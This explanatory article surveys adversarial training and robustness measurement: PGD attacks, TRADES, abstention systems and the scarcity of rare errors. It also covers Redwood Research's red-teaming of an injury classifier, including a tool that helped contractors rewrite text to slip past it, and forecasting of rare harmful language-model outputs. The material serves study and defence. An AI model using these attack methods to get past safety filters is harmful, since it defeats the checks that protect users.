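# Why the last robust errors are hard to remove: scarce data, hard examples and data augmentation in adversarial training

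## Adversarial training and the errors it leaves

Adversarial training teaches a neural network to keep its answer correct when someone alters the input slightly to fool it. Researchers have studied it mostly on image classifiers, networks that assign a picture one label from a fixed list. An ordinary classifier can be very accurate on unaltered images yet have no resistance to such changes. RobustBench, which ranks defended image classifiers, includes one undefended network in its table for the CIFAR-10 dataset. That network labels 94.78% of the test images correctly, but 0.0% once an attacker may shift every colour value slightly. Adversarial training recovers much of the lost accuracy. The remaining errors are hard to remove, and whether more data or more varied data can remove them depends on what kind of errors they are.

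### Adversarial examples and the perturbation budget

An adversarial example is an input that is very close to a normal one but that the network misclassifies. The two images usually look the same to a person.

The perturbation budget, written ε (epsilon), defines "very close" as the largest change an attacker may make. A digital image stores each pixel as three colour values between 0 and 255. Under the most common rule, the ℓ∞ ("L-infinity") limit, the attacker may raise or lower each value independently by up to ε. The usual budget for CIFAR-10 is 8/255, so a red value of 100 can end up anywhere from 92 to 108. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues write in *RobustBench*, the paper behind the leaderboard, that the field chooses its budgets so that the true label should stay the same under every permitted change. All the definitions below depend on that assumption.

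### The min-max objective

Ordinary training looks for network weights θ that make the average loss small. The loss L is a number that grows as the network gives less probability to the correct label. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, replaced the loss at each image with the worst loss anywhere within the budget:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\Big]$$

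Here x is an image, y its label and δ the attacker's change. In the inner maximisation, the attacker looks for the change that raises the loss most, and in the outer minimisation, the trainer looks for weights that keep the loss low even under that change. If the loss inside the brackets were close to zero for an image, no permitted change could fool the network on it, even one from an attack not yet invented.

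Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a deep network of useful size, so training uses an approximation. Croce and colleagues note that computing exact robust accuracy under such a limit is NP-hard even for networks with a single layer.

### One training step

The standard approximation is projected gradient descent (PGD), which climbs the loss in small moves. For each batch of images, a training step goes like this:

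1. Start from a random point within the budget around each image.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the image. It gives, for every colour value, the direction in which a small change would raise the loss.
3. Move every colour value by a fixed amount α in that direction.
4. Pull any value that has left the budget back to its edge. This is the projection, Π in the formula below.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a set number of times.
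6. Hold the altered images fixed, keep their original labels, and update the network's weights by ordinary gradient descent on the loss at those images.

The attack, steps 2 to 5, fits in one line:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y))\big)$$

With α = 2/255, a red value that starts at 100 and has a positive gradient rises to 102, 104, 106 and 108, and the projection then holds it there unless the gradient changes sign. Mądry and colleagues took seven such steps on CIFAR-10. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (Huang, Chen and Lin, 2026) used ten steps of the same size, so this part of the method has changed little in nine years. A training step with a ten-step attack takes nine times the compute of an ordinary one, according to *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson,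 Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024).

In step 6, the weights change only in response to the altered images. It is not obvious that this lowers the worst-case loss, because the worst case moves as the weights change. For smooth functions, a classical result called Danskin's theorem shows that the gradient at the worst point gives a direction that lowers the worst-case loss. Neural networks are not smooth in the required sense, and PGD finds the worst point only approximately, so Mądry and colleagues relied on experiment. They found that the loss on attacked training images fell steadily.

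They also tested how far PGD falls short of the true maximum loss. They restarted the attack from 100,000 random points around each of several test images. The runs ended in many different places, but the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They conjectured from this that no attack using only gradients would do much better. At a budget of 8/255, networks trained on examples made with a single large step instead of PGD overfitted to that narrow set and showed no resistance to PGD.

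Network size also affects the results of adversarial training. When Mądry and colleagues trained small networks against PGD, some predicted the same class for every image. These networks were useless, although no attack could change their predictions. A large CIFAR-10 network reached 87.3% clean accuracy, the share of unaltered test images it labels correctly, and 45.8% accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack. The same architecture reached 95.2% clean accuracy with ordinary training.

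### TRADES: separating accuracy from stability

The min-max objective mixes two demands, that the answer be right and that it stay put. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, pulled them apart. They split robust error, the share of inputs that the network gets wrong either as they are or after some permitted change, into two pieces:

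$$R_{\text{robust}} = R_{\text{clean}} + R_{\text{boundary}}$$

Clean error is the share of inputs that the network gets wrong with no attack at all. Boundary error is the share that it gets right but that lie within ε of a decision boundary, a place where the predicted class changes. Their training method, TRADES, has a loss term for each:

$$L(f(x), y) \;+\; \frac{1}{\lambda}\max_{x'} L(f(x), f(x'))$$

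The first term compares the network's output f(x) on the clean image with the label. The second compares f(x) with the output on an altered image x′ within the budget. In each training step, PGD now searches for the x′ whose output differs most from f(x). The algorithm first adds a tiny amount of random noise to x, because the difference and its gradient are both zero at x itself and PGD could not move from there.

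The factor 1/λ controls the trade-off between clean and robust accuracy. On CIFAR-10 with a mid-sized network, Zhang and colleagues measured 91.31% clean accuracy and 26.53% robust accuracy with 1/λ set to 0.1, and 81.72% and 50.64% with it set to 5. On MNIST, a much easier dataset of handwritten digits, the same increase in 1/λ lowered clean accuracy by only a quarter of a percentage point.

The second term does not use the label y, so it can be computed on unlabeled images. For the same reason, TRADES rewards stable predictions whether or not they are correct.

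### Measuring robustness on CIFAR-10

Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a network classifies correctly under every permitted change. Evaluators estimate it by running attacks and counting the images that the network still classifies correctly. An attack can miss a change that would have caused an error, so the estimate is an upper bound on the true figure, and a weak attack makes a network look more robust than it is.

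AutoAttack is the field's answer to weak attacks. It runs four in sequence:

- PGD with automatic step sizes, on the usual cross-entropy loss
- the same attack on a loss built from the gap between the network's class scores
- FAB, which looks for the smallest change that alters the predicted class
- Square Attack, which uses no gradients and works only from the network's outputs

Each attack runs on the images that have survived so far, and an image counts as robustly correct only if it survives all four. The largest TRADES network scored 56.61% under the 20-step PGD attack in the TRADES paper and 53.08% under AutoAttack.

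AutoAttack can also overestimate robustness. MeanSparse, a method that adds an extra operation to an already trained network, has a robust accuracy of 75.28% under AutoAttack and 73.10% under an attack that evaluators adapted to that operation. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) names MeanSparse the most robust CIFAR-10 model based on the higher figure, but it ranks second based on the lower one.

CIFAR-10 is a set of colour photographs, each 32 by 32 pixels, with 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. Its ten classes are airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck. One percentage point of test accuracy is therefore 100 images. The task is nearly solved when there is no attacker, since the best ordinary classifier reaches 99.5% accuracy. The 98 defended models that Bunzel collected average 87.49% clean accuracy and 53.44% robust accuracy at 8/255. Their clean accuracy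 is on average 7.59 points lower than that of ordinary networks with the same or a similar design.

### Four groups of inputs

Inputs fall into four groups, depending on whether the network's answer is right and whether it stays the same under every perturbation within the budget. The counts below are invented and assume a test set of 1,000 images.

| | Prediction stays the same throughout the budget | Prediction changes somewhere within the budget |
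|---|---|---|
| **Clean prediction correct** | correct and stable: 700 | correct but unstable: 180 |
| **Clean prediction wrong** | wrong and stable: 50 | wrong and unstable: 70 |

Clean accuracy is the top row total, 880 of 1,000 images, or 88%. Robust accuracy includes only the images that are both correct and stable, so it is 70%.

The remaining 180 + 50 + 70 = 300 images, or 30%, are robust error. In Zhang and colleagues' terms, 12 of those percentage points are clean error and 18 are boundary error.

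Robust inaccuracy is the share of inputs for which the network's prediction is wrong and stable. Here it is 5%, or 50 images. The idea comes from *Just Avoid Robust Inaccuracy*, in which Merkli, Bielik and colleagues found that robustly trained networks are often both robust and inaccurate on many samples. They warn of a false sense of safety. Someone who trusts stable predictions will also trust the wrong ones on these 50 images.

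Robust error and robust inaccuracy can change independently. Suppose a new training method stabilizes the network's predictions on 40 of the 70 wrong and unstable images, which remain wrong. Robust error stays at 30%, while robust inaccuracy rises from 5% to 9%. If the method instead stabilizes predictions on 60 of the 180 correct but unstable images, robust error falls to 24% and robust inaccuracy stays at 5%.

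Zhang and colleagues give a toy case in which the two come apart completely. Points lie on a line from 0 to 1, and the correct label alternates between two classes on successive stretches, each of length ε. A classifier that knows the exact rule makes no clean errors, yet every point lies within ε of a stretch with the other label, so its robust error is 100% and its robust inaccuracy is zero. A classifier that always answers "positive" is wrong on half the points and never changes its mind. Its robust error is 50%, and all of that is robust inaccuracy. Judged by robust error alone, the constant answer wins. (The case is artificial in one important way: the true label changes within the budget, which the usual choice of ε is meant to rule out.)

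Imperfect attacks also make measured robust error too low, because they miss changes that would have worked on correctly classified images. They make measured robust inaccuracy too high, because they miss changes that would have altered the prediction on misclassified images, so those wrong predictions seem more stable than they are.

### Which errors are the last few percent

On CIFAR-10, the main test bed, robust error is far above a few percent. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still ranks a network by Bartoldson and colleagues first at 8/255. That network has 93.68% clean accuracy and 73.71% robust accuracy. Its 26.29% robust error consists of 632 test images that it misclassifies without an attack and another 1,997 that it misclassifies only under AutoAttack.

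The remaining robust error falls as the perturbation limit shrinks. At a limit of 1/255, an eighth of the usual one, Merkli and colleagues raised a pre-trained network's robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 26.2% to 87.8%, using a combined system that relies on robustness to decide when one of its models should abstain. Even at this small limit, 12.2% robust error remains.

Robust error is lower on easier data. On MNIST, with a perturbation budget of 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, the TRADES network kept 95.60% robust accuracy under a 1,000-step PGD attack, an error of 4.4%. Mądry and colleagues measured 89.3% for their own MNIST network under 100 steps with 20 restarts. Because the attacks differ, the gap between the two figures is weak evidence of which network is better. When Zhang and colleagues reduced the task to telling a 1 from a 3, with a budget of 0.1, robust error fell below 1%.

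Robust errors can also become rare on the training set while they remain common on the test set, which leaves the network few errors to learn from. Huang and colleagues describe this pattern, called robust overfitting, in which the training loss keeps falling while robustness on test images gets worse.

Robust inaccuracy can never exceed clean error, so it must be small in an accurate network. For the leading CIFAR-10 entry, it is at most 6.32%. The leaderboard's figures do not separate stable wrong answers from unstable ones, so they do not show how much of the 6.32% is stable.

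## How the training signal shrinks as errors become rare

An accurate network gives few answers that are both wrong and stable. A training method that aims to remove those answers therefore has few examples to learn from, and even fewer as it succeeds. Merkli and colleagues developed such a method in 2022. It targets robust inaccuracy, which is usually much smaller than robust error, so it runs short of examples sooner than ordinary adversarial training.

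### Training a network to be stable only where it is right

TRADES rewards steady predictions even where they are wrong. Merkli and colleagues wanted steadiness only where the network is right. Write F(x) for the predicted class, and let x′ range over every image within the budget. Their two aims are then:

$$\text{raise}\;\; P\big[F(x)=y \;\text{and}\; F(x')=F(x)\ \text{for all } x'\big]$$

$$\text{lower}\;\; P\big[F(x)\neq y \;\text{and}\; F(x')=F(x)\ \text{for all } x'\big]$$

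The upper line is robust accuracy and the lower one is robust inaccuracy. Both are shares of images, which jump when a single image switches groups, so gradient descent cannot work on them directly and training needs a smooth loss instead. In Merkli's code repository, *robust-abstain*, that loss is called L_ERA, for "empirical robustness abstain", where "empirical" means that robustness is tested with an attack. A companion loss, L_CRA, covers certified robustness, which is mathematically guaranteed.

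Training can remove an image from the wrong and stable group either by correcting the prediction or by bringing a decision boundary within the budget, which leaves the prediction wrong but makes it unstable. In the invented test set of 1,000 images, 50 predictions are wrong and stable. If training makes 40 of them unstable without correcting them, robust inaccuracy falls from 5% to 1%, while robust error stays at 30%.

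Merkli and colleagues took networks that other groups had already trained adversarially, several of them at 8/255 and listed on RobustBench, and trained them further with the new loss at smaller budgets. The example command in the repository uses a budget of 2/255, batches of 200 images and 50 passes through the data. Besides CIFAR-10, the repository covers CIFAR-100 (a similar set with 100 classes), traffic signs, and a private set of rail defect images.

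### Abstaining when the prediction is unstable

An unstable wrong answer is better than a stable one only if somebody acts on the instability. Merkli and colleagues' system abstains when the prediction is unstable. It runs an attack around each image and answers only if the attack fails to change the predicted class. This requires no label, so it works on new images.

On the invented test set, the system would answer 750 of the 1,000 unattacked images and get 50 (6.7%) of those answers wrong. After the training described above, it would answer 710 and get 10 (1.4%) wrong.

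An exact check would also catch most attacks. Suppose the network classifies an image x correctly and an attacker moves it to x′, where the prediction is wrong. Since x lies within ε of x′, an exact search around x′ would find x and its different predicted class, and the system would abstain. The protection is weaker for images that the network misclassifies without any attack. If such an image is near a decision boundary, the attacker can push it deeper into the wrong region, where the prediction is stable, and the system gives the wrong answer.

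In practice the check is a gradient attack, which can fail to find the way back to x. Walter, Adilova and colleagues (2026) found in *When Flatness Does (Not) Guarantee Adversarial Robustness* that adversarial examples often lie in large, flat regions where the model is confidently wrong. A gradient attack that starts in such a region has little gradient to follow, so a wrong prediction may well appear stable.

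Robust accuracy alone does not show how abstaining can worsen a classifier's performance on unattacked inputs. *Playing it Safe* (2019) gives the extreme case of a classifier that always abstains, which has 0% adversarial error and 100% error on natural images. In *Robust Adversarial Classification via Abstaining*, Al Makdah, Katewa and Pasqualetti (2021) proved for a two-class model that a classifier with an abstain option can become more robust only by performing worse on unattacked inputs, whatever rule it uses to abstain. They saw the same trade-off in experiments on MNIST.

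Many evaluations also do not penalise a system for rejecting an altered image instead of classifying it. *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection* (2023) criticises this because a system can then reject many slightly altered inputs that it could have classified correctly. It proposes a penalty that is highest for rejecting nearly unaltered inputs and never rises as the alteration grows.

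The number of errors that abstention removes depends on how many images the system may skip. In *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021), a robust CIFAR-10 network abstained on the 2% of test images with the most uncertain labels. Its robust accuracy on the rest was 60.4%, up from 59.5%, and its clean accuracy rose from 89.7% to 90.3%. By these figures, about 170 of the 200 skipped images were robust errors, so the images were well chosen, but about 3,880 of the original 4,050 robust errors remained.

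### Why the stability check needs twice the budget

An attacker may also want to make the system abstain on an image it would otherwise classify correctly. Preventing this requires the prediction to be stable over a region twice as wide as the attacker's budget.

The system receives only the image x′, which may already be ε away from the original, x. It searches everything within ε of x′, so the search can include images 2ε from x. For the check to succeed wherever the attacker puts x′, the prediction must be the same everywhere within 2ε of x.

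With a budget of 1/255, an attacker can raise a red value of 100 to 101 or lower it to 99. The check then covers 100 to 102 in the first case and 98 to 100 in the second, so it can reach values up to two steps from the original. Merkli and colleagues therefore measured the network's own robustness at 1/255 and the reliability of the check at 2/255.

The doubling makes the method much harder to use at larger budgets. At the usual budget of 8/255, predictions would have to hold at 16/255. Even the leading CIFAR-10 network is correct and stable on fewer than three quarters of test images at 8/255, and that share can only be lower at 16/255.

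### Letting a second model answer

A system that abstains still has to do something with the images it declines. Merkli and colleagues pass them to a second network, trained in the ordinary way, which is more accurate but has little resistance to attack. The design goes back to Müller, Balunovic and Vechev (2021), in *Certify or Predict*, who combined an accurate network with a smaller certified one. In the notation of Horváth, Müller and colleagues (2022), in *Robust and Accurate*, slightly simplified, the combined prediction is:

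$$F(x) = S(x)\cdot F_{\text{robust}}(x) + \big(1-S(x)\big)\cdot F_{\text{accurate}}(x)$$

The selector S(x) is 1 when the robust network should classify the image and 0 when the accurate network should. Merkli and colleagues set S(x) to 1 when the robust network's prediction is stable. The doubled check matters most here because an attacker who can flip S from 1 to 0 sends the image to the accurate network, which is easy to fool.

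On CIFAR-10 at 1/255, robust accuracy rises from 26.2% for the accurate network alone to 87.8% for the combined system, and the gain comes from the images that the robust network now classifies. Clean accuracy did not suffer (97.8% before, 98.0% after), because the robust network classifies only the images on which it is stable, and it is nearly always right on those. The 0.2-point rise is a net gain of 20 test images, about what chance could produce.

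This does not contradict Al Makdah and colleagues, who analysed a single classifier that abstains on some inputs. Every abstention on a clean image counts against that classifier, but in the combined system a second network answers those images, usually correctly.

Of the 1,220 test images that still counted as robust errors, the combined system misclassified 200 without an attack, so its robust inaccuracy is at most 2%.

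Horváth and colleagues built a certified version, in which the guarantee covers both the selector and the robust network. They tested it on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, against changes with a total (ℓ2) size of up to 1.0. The selector sends an image to the robust network when that network's entropy, a measure of how evenly it spreads its probability over the classes, is below a threshold. With a strict threshold, the system had 80.0% clean accuracy and 28.2% certified accuracy. The accurate network alone had 83.4% and zero, and the robust network alone had 57.2% and 42.2%.

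At the strict threshold, the selector provably sent 31.8% of images to the robust network, 3.6 points more than the share the system provably classified correctly. The predictions for some of those extra images may be stable but wrong. Even a selector that picks only the most confident predictions can let through a few such errors.

One can also mix the two networks' outputs instead of choosing between them. *MixedNUTS* (2024) transforms the class scores of a robust and an ordinary network with a formula that has only three adjustable parameters, then averages the resulting probabilities. On CIFAR-100, this raised clean accuracy by 7.86 points and lowered robust accuracy by 0.87 points, without further training of either network.

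All these designs depend on knowing when to trust the robust network, which also has to be learned from examples. *Two Coupled Rejection Metrics Can Tell Adversarial Examples Apart* (Pang, 2022) relays an argument that learning a robust rejector may face the same accuracy bottleneck as learning a robust classifier, possibly because of a lack of data.

### The runs with and without AutoAugment

Merkli and colleagues also trained with AutoAugment, an automatically found recipe for varying the training images. Their repository lists TRADES and L_ERA runs at both 1/255 and 2/255, each with and without AutoAugment, all starting from the same pre-trained robust network. Comparing these runs can separate the effect of the augmentation from the effect of the loss.

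The repository's README lists these runs by name but gives no accuracies, and the paper's abstract does not mention AutoAugment, so neither shows whether the augmentation lowered robust inaccuracy. It could plausibly help, because a network that no longer errs on a training image may still err on an augmented copy of it, and each such error gives the network something new to learn from.

### How few examples remain

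The following calculations use the batch size of 200 to illustrate how scarce errors can become. Merkli and colleagues did not report these numbers.

One pass through the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10 takes 250 batches. If 1% of the images (500) show the failure that training is meant to remove, each batch contains two of them on average, and about 13% of batches contain none. If 0.1% of the images (50) show it, one appears every five batches on average, and about 82% of batches contain none.

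For a loss that penalises only predictions that are both wrong and stable, this means the penalty contributes nothing to four updates in five. Those updates depend only on the rest of the objective, which rewards robust accuracy. They may undo some of the penalty's effect, because making predictions more stable in general can also make wrong ones more stable.

An ordinary loss such as cross-entropy never falls to zero, so every image has some influence, but correctly classified images can still outweigh the rare errors. The gradient of cross-entropy with respect to the correct class's score is p − 1, where p is the probability the network gives the correct class. Say p is 0.95 on images the network gets right and 0.1 on images it gets wrong. Each correct image then contributes a gradient of size 0.05, and each error contributes one of size 0.9.

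In a batch with two errors, the errors contribute 1.8 and the other 198 images 9.9, so the errors supply 15% of the total. If only 0.1% of images are errors, their average share is below 2%. (The comparison is rough, because pushes from different images can cancel or reinforce one another.)

A trainer can give the errors more weight, but that does not make them more varied. Over 50 passes, the network would process 2,500 failures, but these would be the same 50 pictures repeated, and it may memorise them. If failures came in 100 equally common kinds, such as frogs against dark leaves or trucks seen from the front, a random sample of 500 failures would include about 99 kinds. A sample of 50 would include about 40, so the network would have no examples of the other 60 or so to learn from.

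This scarcity does not explain most of the robust error on CIFAR-10 at a perturbation budget of 8/255. If a network still fails on 20% of its attacked training images, a batch of 200 contains about 40 failures, which is enough to learn from. Training errors become scarce when the perturbation budget is very small, when the task is easy, after robust overfitting, or when the goal is to reduce robust inaccuracy in an already accurate network.

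### Why progress is hard to measure

Rare errors are as scarce in the test set as in the training set. If a network makes ten errors on 10,000 test images, its measured error rate is 0.1%, but the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 0.05% to 0.18%. This interval comes from the Clopper–Pearson method, the standard exact method for counts of successes and failures, which Horváth and colleagues also use for their guarantees.

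Suppose a new training method halves the errors to five. The confidence interval for its error rate runs from about 0.02% to 0.12%, which overlaps the old one. Testing both networks on the same images helps, because a researcher can then count the images on which they differ. But even if the new network corrects five errors and adds none, two equally good networks that differed on five images would produce a split this one-sided about 6% of the time, so the researcher could not be confident that the new method is better.

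Even if a network makes no errors on n test images, its true error rate could be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is below one in a million would take about three million tests without an error.

None of these intervals accounts for errors that an attack missed. When an attack finds only a few errors, a few missed ones can double the total.

### Searching for failures by hand

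When failures rarely turn up by chance, researchers can pay people to look for them. In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, tried this with text instead of images. They studied high-stakes reliability, where a single failure in use could be catastrophic and good average performance is not enough.

The experiment uses a harmless stand-in for catastrophe. A language model reads three sentences of a story and proposes the next one. A classifier then scores the proposal and blocks it if it seems to introduce an injury to a character. A failure occurs when the classifier lets through a sentence that does introduce an injury.

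The attacker here has no perturbation budget and may write any text. Human labellers decide whether it describes an injury. This avoids assuming that the correct label stays the same within a small region, but it makes every new training example expensive.

Ziegler and colleagues dealt with scarcity from the start. Only 2.4% of ordinary snippets (a prompt with its continuation) contained an injury, so they selected story passages in which one was more likely and got a training set with 10%. They also repeated the injurious snippets up to five times in training. Then they trained the classifier on three further kinds of examples, each made by attacking an earlier version of it:

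- 1,492 snippets that contractors wrote by hand
- 12,514 paraphrases of successful attacks, generated by the language model GPT-3
- 4,904 snippets that contractors rewrote with the help of a software tool

The tool highlighted the words that most affected the classifier's score. When a contractor clicked on a word, the tool listed plausible replacements, starting with those that lowered the score most. Of the rewritten snippets used for training, 62% were injurious, about 26 times the rate in ordinary text.

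The researchers trained every classifier on 166,210 snippets. When they added attack examples, they removed as many ordinary ones, so any improvement came from the kind of examples rather than their number.

They then measured how long contractors needed to find one new failure. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals.

| | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| **Before adversarial training** | 20 minutes (16 to 24) | 13 minutes (12 to 14) |
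| **After adversarial training** | 44 minutes (31 to 67) | 26 minutes (24 to 29) |

Finding a failure took about twice as long. Without the tool, the time increased 2.2-fold, with an interval from 1.5 to 3.5. The abstract in the conference proceedings gives a threefold increase, which is more than these times support. One person with the tool could still find a failure in the final classifier in under half an hour.

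The remaining failures also seemed milder. One researcher rated the severity of ten snippets per classifier without knowing which classifier each had fooled. In the worst snippet that fooled the original classifier, a character lost his only hand, while the worst that fooled the final one only implied that someone's father had died. This evidence is weak because one person rated only a few snippets. When the researchers themselves attacked the classifiers, they also constructed failures with direct injuries, using different tactics from the contractors.

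Snippets that fooled the final classifier fooled the earlier ones nearly as often. Most of the final classifier's weaknesses had therefore existed from the start, and three rounds of attacks had not exposed them.

As training succeeds, new failures take longer to find. At 13 minutes each, finding 1,000 takes about 217 hours of work, and at 26 minutes it takes 433. A further doubling would bring the total to nearly 900 hours. In image classification, PGD automatically generates an attack on every training image, so the search mainly requires compute. When only a person can judge the result, each round of training increases the labor needed for the next.

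On ordinary text, the experiment could not detect any improvement. Ziegler and colleagues collected 100,033 new snippets, had at least two people label each one, and found 2,447 injuries. The original and final classifiers each missed two of these, and one intermediate version missed three. With two misses, the confidence interval for the miss rate runs from about 0.01% to 0.3%, so the classifiers' true rates could differ many times over without the test detecting it. The researchers give this as an example of how expensive random sampling becomes for very reliable classifiers.

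The low miss rate is due in large part to strict thresholds. The filter blocked a sentence if the classifier estimated a chance of injury of 0.2% or more, so it also rejected about a quarter of the harmless snippets. These rejections mattered little here because the story generator could propose another sentence, and readers rated the filtered stories about as highly as unfiltered ones. Such strict thresholds would not suit a task with only one good answer, because the filter could reject that answer.

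Redwood later added a note to its summary of the project saying that the tone was "overly positive considering our somewhat weak results" (as read on the podcast BlueDot Narrated).

### Estimating failures too rare to observe

More recent research on language models has looked for ways to learn from tests that find no failures. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) addresses the difference in scale between testing and deployment. Developers test a model on hundreds or thousands of queries, but users then send it billions, so a failure that never appears in testing can still be certain to appear after deployment.

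A language model can give different answers to the same query, so each query has a probability of producing a harmful answer, which Jones and colleagues call the elicitation probability. A test that records only "failed" or "did not fail" does not measure this probability. A query that fails once in 10,000 tries and another that fails once in 50 will usually both pass a single test, even though the second is 200 times as likely to produce a harmful answer.

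"Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors" found that the highest elicitation probabilities grow with the number of queries. Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that only one query in n exceeds. When n is large, −log Q(n) follows a power law, so it shrinks by the same factor each time n grows tenfold.

Suppose −log Q is 8 for the top query in 100 and 4 for the top query in 1,000, which correspond to failure probabilities of 0.03% and 1.8%. The value halves with each tenfold increase in the number of queries, so the forecast is 2 for the top query in 10,000 and 1 for the top query in 100,000, or failure probabilities of 14% and 37%. A tester who tried each of 1,000 queries once might see no failures, although 100,000 queries would include one that fails more than a third of the time.

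Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemicals and biological substances. They fitted the trend to the ten riskiest queries in a small set and compared the forecast with the result from a much larger set. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all their settings, some with as few as 100 test queries, 72% were that close. The trend's forecasts were too low in 34% of cases, while a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores gave forecasts that were too low in 72%.

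A factor of ten is a wide margin, and fitting only ten points makes the forecast sensitive to which queries are in the test. The method also assumes that test queries and later queries come from the same source. An attacker who studies the model and adapts, as in a PGD attack on an image classifier, breaks that assumption.

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) studies a related quantity, the probability that at least one of n future queries will be riskier than some threshold τ. If the queries are independent and each stays at or below τ with probability q, this probability is 1 − qⁿ. When one query in 1,000 exceeds the threshold, it is 63% for 1,000 queries and above 99.99% for 10,000. The paper's experiment used 309 queries with 25 paraphrases each, and estimated risks on 30% of them to predict the risks of the other 70%.

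A forecast can show where to look for the failures that training needs, although it does not supply them by itself. Jones and colleagues made the automated search for failures more efficient by using their forecasts to divide computing time among several language models that generate attacks.

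## Why a small set of errors can lie close to most inputs

Even if a network makes only one error in a million, most inputs can lie close enough to an error for an attacker to reach it with small changes. This can happen when the input space has many dimensions. A CIFAR-10 image, for example, is a point in a space with 3,072 dimensions, one for each colour value. Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (first titled *Adversarial Spheres*), studied the problem on an artificial task simple enough to analyse mathematically.

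### Two spheres in 500 dimensions

The data are points with 500 coordinates, half spread evenly over a sphere of radius 1 and half over a sphere of radius 1.3 with the same centre. The network must decide which sphere each point comes from. A simple rule does this perfectly by checking whether the point's distance from the centre is above or below 1.15.

Gilmer and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers on 50 million points, and it made no errors on 20 million new ones. They then attacked it with a version of PGD that moves a point only along the surface of its own sphere, so the correct label never changes. On the inner sphere, the attack found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from random starting points. By comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart. These are straight-line (ℓ2) distances, unlike the ℓ∞ limit of 8/255. The attack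 found no errors in networks trained on data with fewer than 100 dimensions.

A second, simpler network shows how such errors arise. Its decision boundary is an ellipsoid, a stretched sphere:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{500} \alpha_i z_i^2 = 1$$

Here the z's are the coordinates of the input after a rotation, and the α's depend on the learned weights. The network classifies every input correctly if every α lies between 1/1.3² (about 0.59) and 1. After training on 50 million points, all the α's were in this range. After training on one million, the network still made no errors on 20 million test points, but most of the α's were outside the range. The paper's text puts the number at 325 of 500, and a figure caption puts it at 394.

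These wrong values rarely matter for a random point, because its length is spread over all 500 axes, so the values that are too high and those that are too low average out. But an attacker can move a point on the inner sphere towards the axes where α is above 1, until the sum exceeds 1 and the network gives the wrong answer.

Training can create such errors. When Gilmer and colleagues started from correct α's and continued training, the average loss fell, but after 1,000 steps the attack could find errors again. *Ironing Out the Squiggles*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, points out that a person would not need a million points to notice that every one has length 1 or 1.3.

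### Concentration of measure

Errors can be rare and still lie close to most inputs because of concentration of measure. In many high-dimensional distributions, almost all points lie close to any set that contains a reasonable share of them.

On a three-dimensional globe with radius 1, a cap around the north pole that covers 1% of the surface extends only 11.5 degrees from the pole, and its edge is a straight-line distance of 1.27 from the equator. On a sphere with radius 1 in 500 dimensions, a cap covering 1% of the surface extends to within 6 degrees of the equator. This happens because each coordinate of a random point on the sphere roughly follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1/√500, or 0.045. About 95% of the surface therefore lies within 0.09 of the equator, whichever direction one chooses as north, and the cap begins 0.10 above the equator.

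A cap is also the best case for the defender. Among all error regions of a given size, it has the largest average distance from the other points on the sphere. Gilmer and colleagues used this known result to bound the average distance d to the nearest error for any network with error rate μ on the inner sphere:

$$d \lesssim \frac{z(\mu)}{\sqrt{n}}$$

Here n is the number of dimensions, and z(μ) is the value that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability μ. The formula is approximate, but it closely matched distances that the researchers measured to simulated caps. In 500 dimensions it gives:

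| Error rate | z | Largest possible average distance |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.33 | 0.10 |
| 0.01% | 3.72 | 0.17 |
| 0.0001% | 4.75 | 0.21 |

Reducing the error rate ten-thousandfold only doubles the maximum possible average distance from an input to the nearest error. An average distance of 0.30 would require an error rate of about one in 100 billion.

If a network errs on 1% of the inner sphere and an attacker can move points by 0.2, about 98% of points are errors or within reach of one, even if the errors form a cap. The robust error is therefore about 98%.

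Gilmer and colleagues trained 60 networks with three architectures and five training-set sizes, and the average distance to an error was always close to the maximum that the bound allows for the measured error rate. The network that made no errors on 20 million points was probably further from this maximum. Ten million of those points were on the inner sphere, so its error rate there was at most about three in ten million (with 95% confidence). The bound would therefore allow an average distance of at least 0.22, compared with the observed 0.18.

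The bound does not apply to a classifier with no errors, such as the rule based on distance from the centre. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) describes another method that solves the two-sphere task almost perfectly, with or without an attacker, from a modest amount of data. The task is therefore possible, but a network that is only almost perfect remains easy to attack.

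### Errors in random noise

Gilmer and colleagues could prove their bound because they knew exactly how the data were distributed. Nobody knows the distribution of photographs, but adding random noise to a photograph produces images with a known distribution. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) used this in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* to connect adversarial examples with errors on noisy images, which researchers had mostly studied separately.

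Suppose each colour value, on a scale from 0 to 1, receives independent normal noise with standard deviation σ = 0.1. A noisy copy of a CIFAR-10 image then typically lies 0.1 × √3072, or about 5.5, from the original. If the network misclassifies a share μ of these copies and its decision boundary is flat, the distance from the original to the nearest error is:

$$d = \sigma\, z(\mu)$$

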